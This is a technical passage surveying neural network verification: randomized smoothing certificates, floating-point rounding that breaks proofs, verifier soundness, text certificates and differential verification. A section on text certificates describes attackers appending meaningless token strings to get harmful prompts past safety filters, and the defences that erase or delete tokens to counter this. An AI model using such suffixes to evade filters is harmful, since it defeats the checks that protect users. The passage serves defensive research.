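Class A wins as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Φ is increasing, so we only need to compare the expressions inside the outer brackets, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

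For example, let pA = 0.99, pB = 0.01 and σ = 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A change of length 1 could lower the probability of A from 0.99 to 0.63 at worst, and a change of length 1.16 could lower it to one half.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because some base classifier with those probabilities would change its majority answer just beyond R. For a two-class linear classifier, R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so researchers have also adapted smoothing to language models and reused its samples after compressing a network, which later sections cover.

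Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. As Brau and colleagues explain, applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's probability gives a function of the input whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The difference between two such functions has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R again.

### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

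1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input, and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and count how many belong to class A.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit on pA that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If this limit is above one half, return class A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the limit in place of pA. Otherwise abstain.

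Step 2 uses fresh copies because a class chosen for its high count in one sample tends to look more probable in that sample than it is. The radius in step 4 comes from replacing pB in the earlier formula with 1 − pA, its largest possible value. This is simple but can understate the radius when there are many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that estimating both probabilities can certify an input even when pA is below one half. With pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.2, for instance, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the simplified procedure abstains.

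The number of samples also limits the radius. Suppose all n copies belong to class A. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so the lower limit is the value of p at which pⁿ = α:

p = α^(1/n)

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is about 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.8, so no certificate can exceed about 3.8σ, even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit only to about 4.35σ.

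Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a class without certifying a radius can use far fewer noisy copies of the image, and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. The prediction procedure abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ImageNet test images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

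### What a smoothing certificate covers

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the base network, and holds with high probability. For example, suppose the two-ReLU example is used as a base classifier that answers "low" if f ≤ 2.5 and "high" otherwise. At (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, it answers "low" on about 99.36% of noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 1.245. The base classifier's safe radius is 1.25.

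Suppose the base classifier wrongly answers "high" within a disc of radius 0.001 around the point (0.1, 0). The base classifier then has an adversarial example only 0.1 away from (0, 0). But only two in a million noisy copies land in the disc, so the vote and the certified radius hardly change. The smoothed classifier is robust even though the base classifier isn't, so a user who runs the base network once, without noise, gets no guarantee.

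The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as ten. Predictions also use random samples, so each has a small chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer. The certificate rules out a different majority class within the certified radius, but an attacker can still push the two leading classes so close to a tie that the procedure abstains.

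Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate requires many more samples. The formula for the cap suggests that the need for more samples is a less serious problem. With 100,000 samples, lowering the rate α from 0.001 to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet depended little on α. A bigger obstacle for smoothing is the number of times the network must be run for each certificate, since a Lipschitz network needs only one run.

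### Removing the noise before classifying

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

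Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to recover images from many levels of noise, so the same model works for different values of σ. They normally generate an image by removing noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues used only the model's first estimate of the clean image. This was much faster and gave higher accuracy. They suggest that each further step adds new noise and destroys information about the original.

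On ImageNet, a 552-million-parameter diffusion model joined to a 305-million-parameter classifier certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier methods. Neither model was retrained. At radius 3 the combination certified 13.1%, below the earlier best of 23.4%.

With heavy noise, the denoiser may produce a clean-looking image of the wrong thing. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang (2024) uses the existing classifier's confidence to identify such images and fine-tunes the classifier only on the others. By contrast, in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) train the classifier on images with deliberately harmful denoising errors. They show that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the denoiser's error in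 estimating the noise, and they search for noise that makes this error as harmful as possible.

The table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. Each method used several noise levels, and each entry comes from the best level for that radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
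| Training on noisy images (2019) | 75 / 61 | 75 / 43 | 66 / 22 | 67 / 49 | 57 / 37 | 57 / 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022), fine-tuned for CIFAR-10 | 91.2 / 79.3 | 91.2 / 65.5 | 81.5 / 35.5 | 82.8 / 71.1 | 77.1 / 54.3 | 60.0 / 29.5 |
| Training on harmful noise (2025) | 75.2 / 69.6 | 75.2 / 62.8 | 75.2 / 46.6 | 79 / 74 | 79 / 64 | 68 / 40 |

The ImageNet figures in the last row come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues. When they fine-tuned that smaller classifier with the 2022 method, it certified 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 42.8% at radius 1, so their own training added about 6 points at radius 0.5 and 4 at radius 1.

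Smoothing certifies far more images than Lipschitz networks do at comparable radii. On ImageNet at radius 1, the 2022 smoothing method certified 54.3% of images, and the largest LipNeXt certified 22.4%. But each of those smoothing certificates required running both the denoiser and the classifier 10,000 times. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy samples per certificate, which took about two minutes at 825 samples per second on a data-centre GPU.

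### Choosing the noise level

The formula for R contains σ as a factor, but more noise also makes the base classifier less certain. Suppose each input is a single number, inputs between −1 and 1 belong to class A, and the input to certify is 0. With σ = 0.5, pA is 0.95 and R is 0.85. With σ = 1, pA falls to 0.68 and R to 0.48. With σ = 1.5, most of the noisy copies fall outside the region, and there is no certificate. Very little noise also limits R, because the sampling cap holds it to 0.38 at σ = 0.1. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the same pattern in more dimensions, with the certified radius rising with σ, peaking and then dropping to zero.

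The best σ therefore varies from image to image. But the attacker's change must not alter σ, because the derivation of R assumes the same noise distribution around the original and the changed input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) meets this condition with a second smoothed classifier that chooses σ from a short list and certifies that its choice stays the same within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and R, and the failure probabilities of the two certificates add up. With 10,000 samples, a certificate took 22.6 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

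On ImageNet, their method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. It beat an earlier adaptive method by 4.8 and 7.0 points at the first two radii. But an unmodified denoiser and classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% and 52.4% at those radii. The fixed version certified nothing at radius 2, which exceeds its sampling cap. The main advantage of their method is therefore that one classifier covers a wider range of radii, though it certifies fewer images at the smaller ones.

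### ℓ∞ changes in high dimensions

Changing each of d input numbers by ε moves the input an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R also covers an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, so √d is about 55 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255.

This allows a rough comparison with certified training. At radius 0.5, the fine-tuned denoiser of Carlini and colleagues had 91.2% natural and 65.5% certified accuracy. AD-CERT had 79.2% and 65.1% for ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. Smoothing therefore matched AD-CERT's certified accuracy at a slightly larger radius than 2/255 requires and kept much more natural accuracy, although its classifier was also trained on many more images and its certificates are only probabilistic. Smoothing did much worse at 8/255, which needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius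 1.75, while AD-CERT certified 35.8% at 8/255.

Larger images make the conversion worse. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to only 0.66/255, less than one step of a pixel value.

Other kinds of noise can't remove this dependence on dimension. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that any noise that gives ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows at least in proportion to ε√d on 99% of the pixels, so on large enough images the noise hides the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that, among noise distributions that are independent across pixels, Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d. Both results apply to methods that treat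 the base classifier as a black box, so they don't rule out better certificates that use the network's structure.

Researchers disagree about how much the dimension d matters for ℓ2 changes. Cohen and colleagues note that their formula doesn't contain d and argue that high-resolution images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. For example, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels divides the noise by four and leaves a recognisable image. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius that shrinks as 1/√d. The paper's method splits each image into two smaller ones and smooths them separately. With two equal halves, the bound is about 2.8 times as large as for the whole image.

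### The average certified radius

Many randomized smoothing papers rank methods by average certified radius, which is the mean of the certified radius R over the test set, with R set to zero for misclassified inputs. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024; presented at a 2025 conference) argues that researchers should stop using this metric.

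Their first objection is that a useless classifier can score well. If it always answers with the same class, every noisy copy agrees, and R grows without limit as the number of samples rises. Consider a test set with two equally common classes, and compare this classifier with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the average radii are:

| Samples | Always the same class | Right on 90% of noisy copies |
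|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice as the number of samples grows, and above 200 the useless classifier stays ahead.

The second objection is that a small gain on an easy input can raise the average as much as a large gain on a hard one. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another input, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. An input with pA below one half adds nothing, so a method can ignore it without lowering the average. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that the training methods with the best averages had lower pA on hard inputs than plain training with noise.

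They then exploited this weakness by dropping hard images during training, giving more weight to easy ones and pushing pA on those as close to 1 as possible. This produced the highest average certified radius yet reported on CIFAR-10. They recommend replacing the average certified radius with the distribution of pA over the test set. For a fixed σ and number of samples, that distribution determines the certified accuracy at every radius. In September 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues still reported the average, along with certified accuracy at each radius.

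## Whether a certificate holds for the deployed model

A certificate applies to a mathematical function, while the deployed model is a program that computes that function approximately on particular hardware. Rounding can make the program's output differ from the function's, and a bug in the verifier can make the certificate false. Even a correct certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set.

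### How rounding can break a proof

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but networks usually run in 32-bit floating point, which stores each number to 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2^25, the numbers it can store are 4 apart, so the computer rounds each result in that range to the nearest multiple of 4.

Suppose a version of the two-ReLU example adds the constant B = 2^25 + 4 to the sum of its ReLUs and then subtracts it again. In real arithmetic this changes nothing, so the claim f ≤ 2.5 is still true on the box. At (1, 0) each ReLU outputs 1, and the program can add the numbers in different orders:

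- (1 + 1) + B − B. The sum B + 2 is halfway between two storable numbers. The standard rule chooses the one whose last binary digit is zero, here B + 4, so the output is 4.
- (B + 1) + 1 − B. Each time the program adds 1, the result rounds back to B, so the output is 0.

The correct output is 2, and 64-bit arithmetic gives it in either order. A verifier that works in 64-bit arithmetic could therefore prove f ≤ 2.5 for a 32-bit program that outputs 4.

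Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the network's exact output, and practically sound if it bounds the output of the deployed program, whose order of operations may vary between runs. They argue that every leading verifier they know of lacks practical soundness, including those that use interval arithmetic to control their own rounding. They also altered networks so that the order of additions or the number format triggers hidden behaviour, and every verifier they tested failed on at least two of these networks.

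Rounding can also defeat certificates for networks that nobody has altered. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked the mixed-integer verifier behind the 95.62% MNIST result in three steps:

1. Dim a certified image until dimming it by a further 10^−7 or so would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed image that comes closest to being misclassified.
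3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10^−7 per pixel until the program misclassifies the image.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network in PyTorch and found wrongly certified images in 82 of 320 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of them. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds left some room for error. Looser bounds don't guarantee a correct certificate, however, and they also built a network for which CROWN's certificate was false.

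### Certificates that allow for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether the slack in Lipschitz bounds is enough to cover rounding errors. The certifier under test was formally verified and computed in exact fractions. Murray found false certificates on ordinary networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the usual radii, a search found no certified test image that the program misclassified after an allowed change.

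An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer, much as B cancels in the example. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found an allowed image that the program classified differently. Similar changes to a Fashion-MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network produced 204 and 370 false certificates respectively. This matters to anyone who uses a certificate to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

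A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds a separate term to the test:

margin > L·ε + E

Here L bounds how fast the exact margin can change, and E bounds how much rounding can change the margin at the original input and anywhere else in the ball. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format. Running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic can give a smaller E.

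The table shows the percentage of test images that each method certified and the network classified correctly. GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that can also account for rounding.

| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measured errors | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
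| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The comparison favours GPUPoly because it had a smaller perturbation set and the version tested counted only part of the 32-bit rounding error. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither method lost any certificates when rounding was taken into account. Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier is unverified Python code.

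Outward rounding is a more general remedy, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In 32-bit arithmetic, the interval for 2 + B then runs from B to B + 4. Subtracting B gives the interval from 0 to 4, which contains both of the wrong outputs. But the verifier has to match the program's number format, and faster ways of computing convolutions may need a different analysis. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

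Another option is to restrict weights and activations to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes any small error. The most extreme version allows only the values 1 and −1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes 45 problems on traffic-sign networks of this kind. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

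### Verifying the program itself

A verifier can also analyse the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) presents 912 small C programs with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One computes SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to 15.00000286. A proof in real arithmetic that the function never decreases therefore doesn't hold for this program.

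Eight leading software verifiers gave correct answers on 11% of the programs on average and wrong answers on 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues conclude that these tools aren't ready to verify neural network code, although they have improved over the years.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complex programs, and their answers are hard to test. If a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, no one notices the mistake until someone finds a counterexample.

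*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by planting counterexamples. Its designers trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, stable answers at most others, so that ordinary attacks would miss the 206 planted points. The 2025 competition used a set of this type in which every property was false, so, as Kaulen and colleagues point out, a verifier that answered "proved" probably had a bug.

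The 2026 set included both true and false properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack before computing bounds, found no counterexamples. Of the 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 and proved the property for 14, but its answer to the remaining one counted as wrong. NeuralSAT had eight wrong answers on this set and 94 across the regular track.

These totals also include invalid or missing counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers. Its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. A low count doesn't show that a tool is sound, either. SobolBox can report a property as proved after sampling and optimising over inputs, a method its developer describes as unsound. It received credit for 204 proofs, and only two of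 its answers counted as wrong.

Rounding also complicates the judging of competitions. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

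Claude Code, an AI coding system, wrote most of Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, over two months. The judges recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but as SobolBox shows, that doesn't prove it is sound. Few users could check such a large program by reading it.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

A verifier that writes out its proof lets users check the result without trusting the verifier. For a branch-and-bound proof, a checker must confirm that the cases cover the whole perturbation set and that each closed case contains no counterexample.

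The second check often needs only a list of multipliers. In the last case of the earlier proof that f ≤ 2.5, f equals 2·x1. A counterexample would need 2·x1 > 2.5, but the box requires x1 ≤ 1. Multiplying the second inequality by 2 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding them may take a long search, but a checker can verify them using only multiplication and addition in exact fractions.

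*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a checker based on this lemma and proves the checker sound. Imandra is a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so the code and the proof of its correctness are in the same system. The competition's organisers list compulsory proofs as a long-term goal.

Even a checked proof applies only to the network as computed in exact real arithmetic. Murray tested a certifier that was also formally verified, and its certificates failed because the network rounded numbers when it ran.

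### Changes outside the perturbation set

Even with exact arithmetic, a small norm ball leaves out many changes that a person would hardly notice. Shifting an image of a thin white line on a black background sideways by one pixel changes some pixel values from 0 to 1, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1, while the largest radius in the MNIST results above is 0.3. Brightening every pixel by 0.35 also takes an image outside a ball of that radius.

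An attacker who moves the input outside the ball can even obtain a valid certificate for a wrong answer. The earlier classifier answers "low" if f ≤ 2.5 and "high" otherwise. If an attacker moves the input from (0, 0) to (2, 0) with a harmless-looking change, the correct answer is still "low", but f is now 4 and the classifier answers "high". No change shorter than 0.75 can bring f back to 2.5, so a verifier can correctly certify "high" at that radius.

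Researchers can exclude certified but wrong predictions from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images. A deployed system doesn't have the labels, so a certificate doesn't show that the answer is right or that nobody has tampered with the input.

### Camera motion, shearing and paraphrase

A verifier can cover other changes if someone can describe them mathematically. One approach is to find the range of values that each pixel takes as the change varies and certify the resulting box. The competition's MetaRoom problems do this for a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. In 2026 the best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. All the pixels also depend on a single camera movement, but the box lets each one vary independently, so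 it contains many images that no camera position could produce.

Another approach puts a generative network in front of the classifier. In the distribution-shift problems, this network takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers describing a shear, and produces the slanted digit. The verifier then searches over those numbers instead of the pixels. Six tools solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The proofs cover only images the generative network can produce, which may differ from real slanted handwriting.

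The safeNLP problems apply the first approach to meaning, using two text classifiers, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries. The designers misspelt, reworded and paraphrased each sentence, partly with a language model. They converted every version into 30 numbers with an existing network, Sentence-BERT, and took the smallest box containing the results. The best tools proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box for 418 of the 1,080 problems and found counterexamples for the other 662.

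The proof covers a network with only 128 hidden neurons, not Sentence-BERT. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

### What softmax and attention do to bounds

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers compare every word with every other word and give each pair a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted average. With two scores s1 and s2, the first weight is

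exp(s1)/(exp(s1) + exp(s2))

If the scores s1 and s2 both lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the weight's numerator at no more than 2.72 and its denominator at no less than 0.74. This gives an upper bound of 3.69 on the weight, although the weight can never exceed 1. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)) gives the exact range, from 0.12 to 0.88.

The next step loses more precision. If both words have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. But a verifier that bounds the two weights separately doesn't enforce that sum, so it allows any average from 0.24 to 1.76.

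Attention scores are also hard to bound, because attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input to compute them. For x and y between −1 and 1, the product (x + 1)(y − 1) is never positive, which gives the linear bound xy ≤ x − y + 1. Similar inequalities give lower bounds. These are loose when x and y are the same number, because xy is then never negative but the bounds allow −1 at x = 0. The number of such products grows with the square of the number of words.

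### The largest verified transformers

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, almost the same result as in 2025. Vibecheck proved 111 and PyRAT proved 70.

The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, so it must also have produced the very fast proofs that no other tool matched. The competition gave it full credit because no other tool found a counterexample. These results call for caution, since ACT proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 networks, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and seven of its answers on the shearing problems counted as wrong. Checkable proofs would settle whether ACT's claims about the transformer properties are correct.

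The competition's much larger image-generating networks also include transformer layers, but only five of their inputs vary. Language models with billions of parameters are more than ten thousand times as large as the competition's vision transformers. Smoothing doesn't require bounds on attention because it uses only the model's outputs.

### Certificates for text

Some text certificates cover attacks that replace words with synonyms from a fixed list. If an attacker can change any six words in a 20-word sentence and each word has eight synonyms, there are about ten billion ways to change exactly six. Bound propagation covers them all at once by bounding the numbers that represent each word. Xu and colleagues certified their sentiment classifier this way. The certificate holds only for substitutions from the list, so it doesn't cover added words or a rewritten sentence.

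Erase-and-check protects a filter that screens prompts for harmful requests. Attackers often add a string of meaningless tokens (words or pieces of words) to get a prompt past such a filter. The method erases possible additions, runs the filter on each shortened prompt, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method allows for, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt. If the filter flags the original, the method is therefore certain to reject the altered prompt, and this guarantee doesn't require computing bounds.

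The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives:

| Additions covered | Runs of the filter |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 |

Every extra run also gives the filter another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 runs would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Shortened versions of the same prompt are similar, so the real figure may be lower. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request, or if the filter fails to flag the original request.

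Smoothing by random edits replaces the exhaustive search with a vote. Suppose the system deletes each token with probability q, and the filter flags a share p of the shortened copies of a harmful prompt. If an attacker inserts k tokens, all of them disappear with probability q^k, and the remaining text is then distributed exactly like a shortened copy of the original. The filter therefore flags the altered prompt with probability at least

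q^k·p

With q = 0.9 and five inserted tokens, p must exceed 0.85 for the filter to keep its majority. With 20 inserted tokens, q must exceed 0.966 even if p is 1. The filter would then receive only about three tokens of a 100-token prompt, which is rarely enough to recognise a harmful request.

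## Why bounds for one network fail to compare two

A deployed network is often a modified version of the one that someone tested or certified. Engineers prune a network by removing weights or neurons, quantise it by storing its weights with fewer digits, or retrain it on new data. They usually check the modified network by measuring its accuracy again. But two networks that are each right on 95% of the test images can disagree on up to 10% of them, and the test covers only those images.

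A stronger check is to prove that the new network f′ stays close to the original f:

|f′(x) − f(x)| < τ for every x in a region

This property is equivalence within τ. For classifiers, a user may instead want top-1 equivalence, where both networks choose the same class on every input in the region.

### One certificate for each network

A robustness certificate covers only one network, but two certificates together can settle some comparisons. If a verifier proves that f and f′ both classify every input in a region as "dog", they are top-1 equivalent there. But this method can't prove equivalence in regions where f isn't robust, even if f′ is an exact copy of f.

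Separate certificates also provide little information about how much two networks' outputs differ. When both inputs range over [−1, 1], the two-ReLU example f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) takes values from 0 to 2, and so does 2 − f, which is also a ReLU network. Both satisfy the claim that the output is at most 2.5, but at (1, 0) f outputs 2 and 2 − f outputs 0.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced differential verification for neural networks, which bounds the difference between two networks directly. They list the dual approach of Dvijotham and colleagues, and the certified defences of Raghunathan and colleagues and of Wong and Kolter, as methods not designed for this purpose. They say that applying such methods directly is often extremely inefficient. Their experiments tested two other verifiers, DeepPoly and ReluVal, and did not measure the dual approach's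 performance.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* that techniques for robustness around one input cannot directly handle questions about several runs of a network. Their own method, which compares two runs of the same network on nearby inputs, still uses a dual. It adds variables for the differences between corresponding neurons and gives the constraints on those variables their own multipliers. Duality therefore does not prevent comparing networks, provided that the problem includes constraints on the differences.

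### Joining two networks into one

Even without such constraints, an ordinary verifier can compare two networks if someone first joins them into a product network. This network passes the same input to f and f′, keeps their hidden layers separate, and subtracts one output from the other in its last layer. For the two-ReLU example and a modified copy, it has two inputs, four ReLUs and one output y = f′(x) − f(x). Equivalence within τ then becomes two specifications of the usual linear form:

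y − τ ≤ 0

−y − τ ≤ 0

(A strict limit requires both left sides to stay below zero.)

Paulsen and colleagues could not test Reluplex because it didn't support the affine hidden layers in their merged networks, but α,β-CROWN accepts product networks. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) ran it on 306 comparisons between ACAS Xu networks and pruned versions of them, with τ = 0.05 and a limit of two minutes each. α,β-CROWN proved equivalence in 121 cases and found counterexamples in 150.

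Comparing two ReLU networks is also no harder in principle than verifying one. Earlier work had shown that deciding equivalence within τ is coNP-complete, so finding a counterexample is NP-complete, as it is for a single network. Teuber and colleagues prove the same for top-1 equivalence. A complete verifier would therefore decide any such comparison eventually, but how long it takes depends on how tight its bounds are, and these can be very loose for product networks.

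### A ReLU compared with itself

The simplest product network subtracts a ReLU from an identical copy:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1

The result is always zero. A verifier that uses triangles gives each copy its own output variable, a for one and a′ for the other, with the same constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ (x + 1)/2

a′ ≥ 0, a′ ≥ x, a′ ≤ (x + 1)/2

At x = 0, the relaxation allows each output to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It therefore allows a = 0.5 and a′ = 0, and the bound on the difference is 0.5. Both copies receive the same x, but no constraint requires equal inputs to produce equal outputs.

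For a neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u, the triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is

−ul/(u − l)

Each pair of matching unstable neurons can increase the bound by as much as this amount times the magnitude of the neuron's output weight. The amount depends on the range of the neuron's input but not on the difference between the networks, so making the networks more alike doesn't remove the error.

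Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the functions 2.1x and 2x on the same interval. Without ReLUs, a verifier that keeps the formulas can subtract them to get the exact difference, 0.1x. With ReLUs, the true difference lies between 0 and 0.1, but subtracting the ranges [0, 2.1] and [0, 2] gives [−2, 2.1]. Triangle relaxations narrow this to [−1, 1.05]. If the weight 2.1 were 2.001, the true difference would never exceed 0.001, but the triangle relaxations would still allow slightly more than 1.

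Extra layers can add to the error. Suppose both copies feed their output into a second neuron that computes ReLU(2a − 1). At x = 0.5, the triangles allow a = 0.75 and a′ = 0.5. The second neuron's triangle then allows an output of 0.75 in one copy and 0 in the other. The bound on the difference rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the true difference is still zero.

### The same bound from opposite multipliers

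The dual method works with the exact ReLU, so it might seem able to avoid this error. In the product network, the two affine equations are z = x and z′ = x. Give them the opposite multipliers μ = −t and μ′ = t. The term for the input is −(μ + μ′)x, which is zero because the multipliers cancel. Two small problems remain:

- maximise −tz + ReLU(z) for z between −1 and 1
- maximise tz′ − ReLU(z′) for z′ between −1 and 1

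For t from 0 to 1, the maximum for z is the larger of t and 1 − t, and the maximum for z′ is 0. At t = 0 their sum is 1, the same as the interval bound. The best choice is t = ½, which gives 0.5 again.

No other multipliers can improve on this, because the best dual bound for a ReLU network equals the linear program's.

The semidefinite relaxation also gives 0.5 here. Its matrix can average the cases x = 1 and x = −1, so that one copy has an average output of 0.5 while the other copy's output stays at zero.

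### The two-ReLU example compared with itself

We can join two copies of f over the original box. Every ReLU has input limits of −2 and 2, so its triangle allows outputs up to 1 when the input is zero. At the point (0, 0), all four ReLUs have an input of zero. The triangles allow both ReLUs in one copy to output 1 and both in the other to output 0, so the bound on the difference between the copies' outputs is 2.

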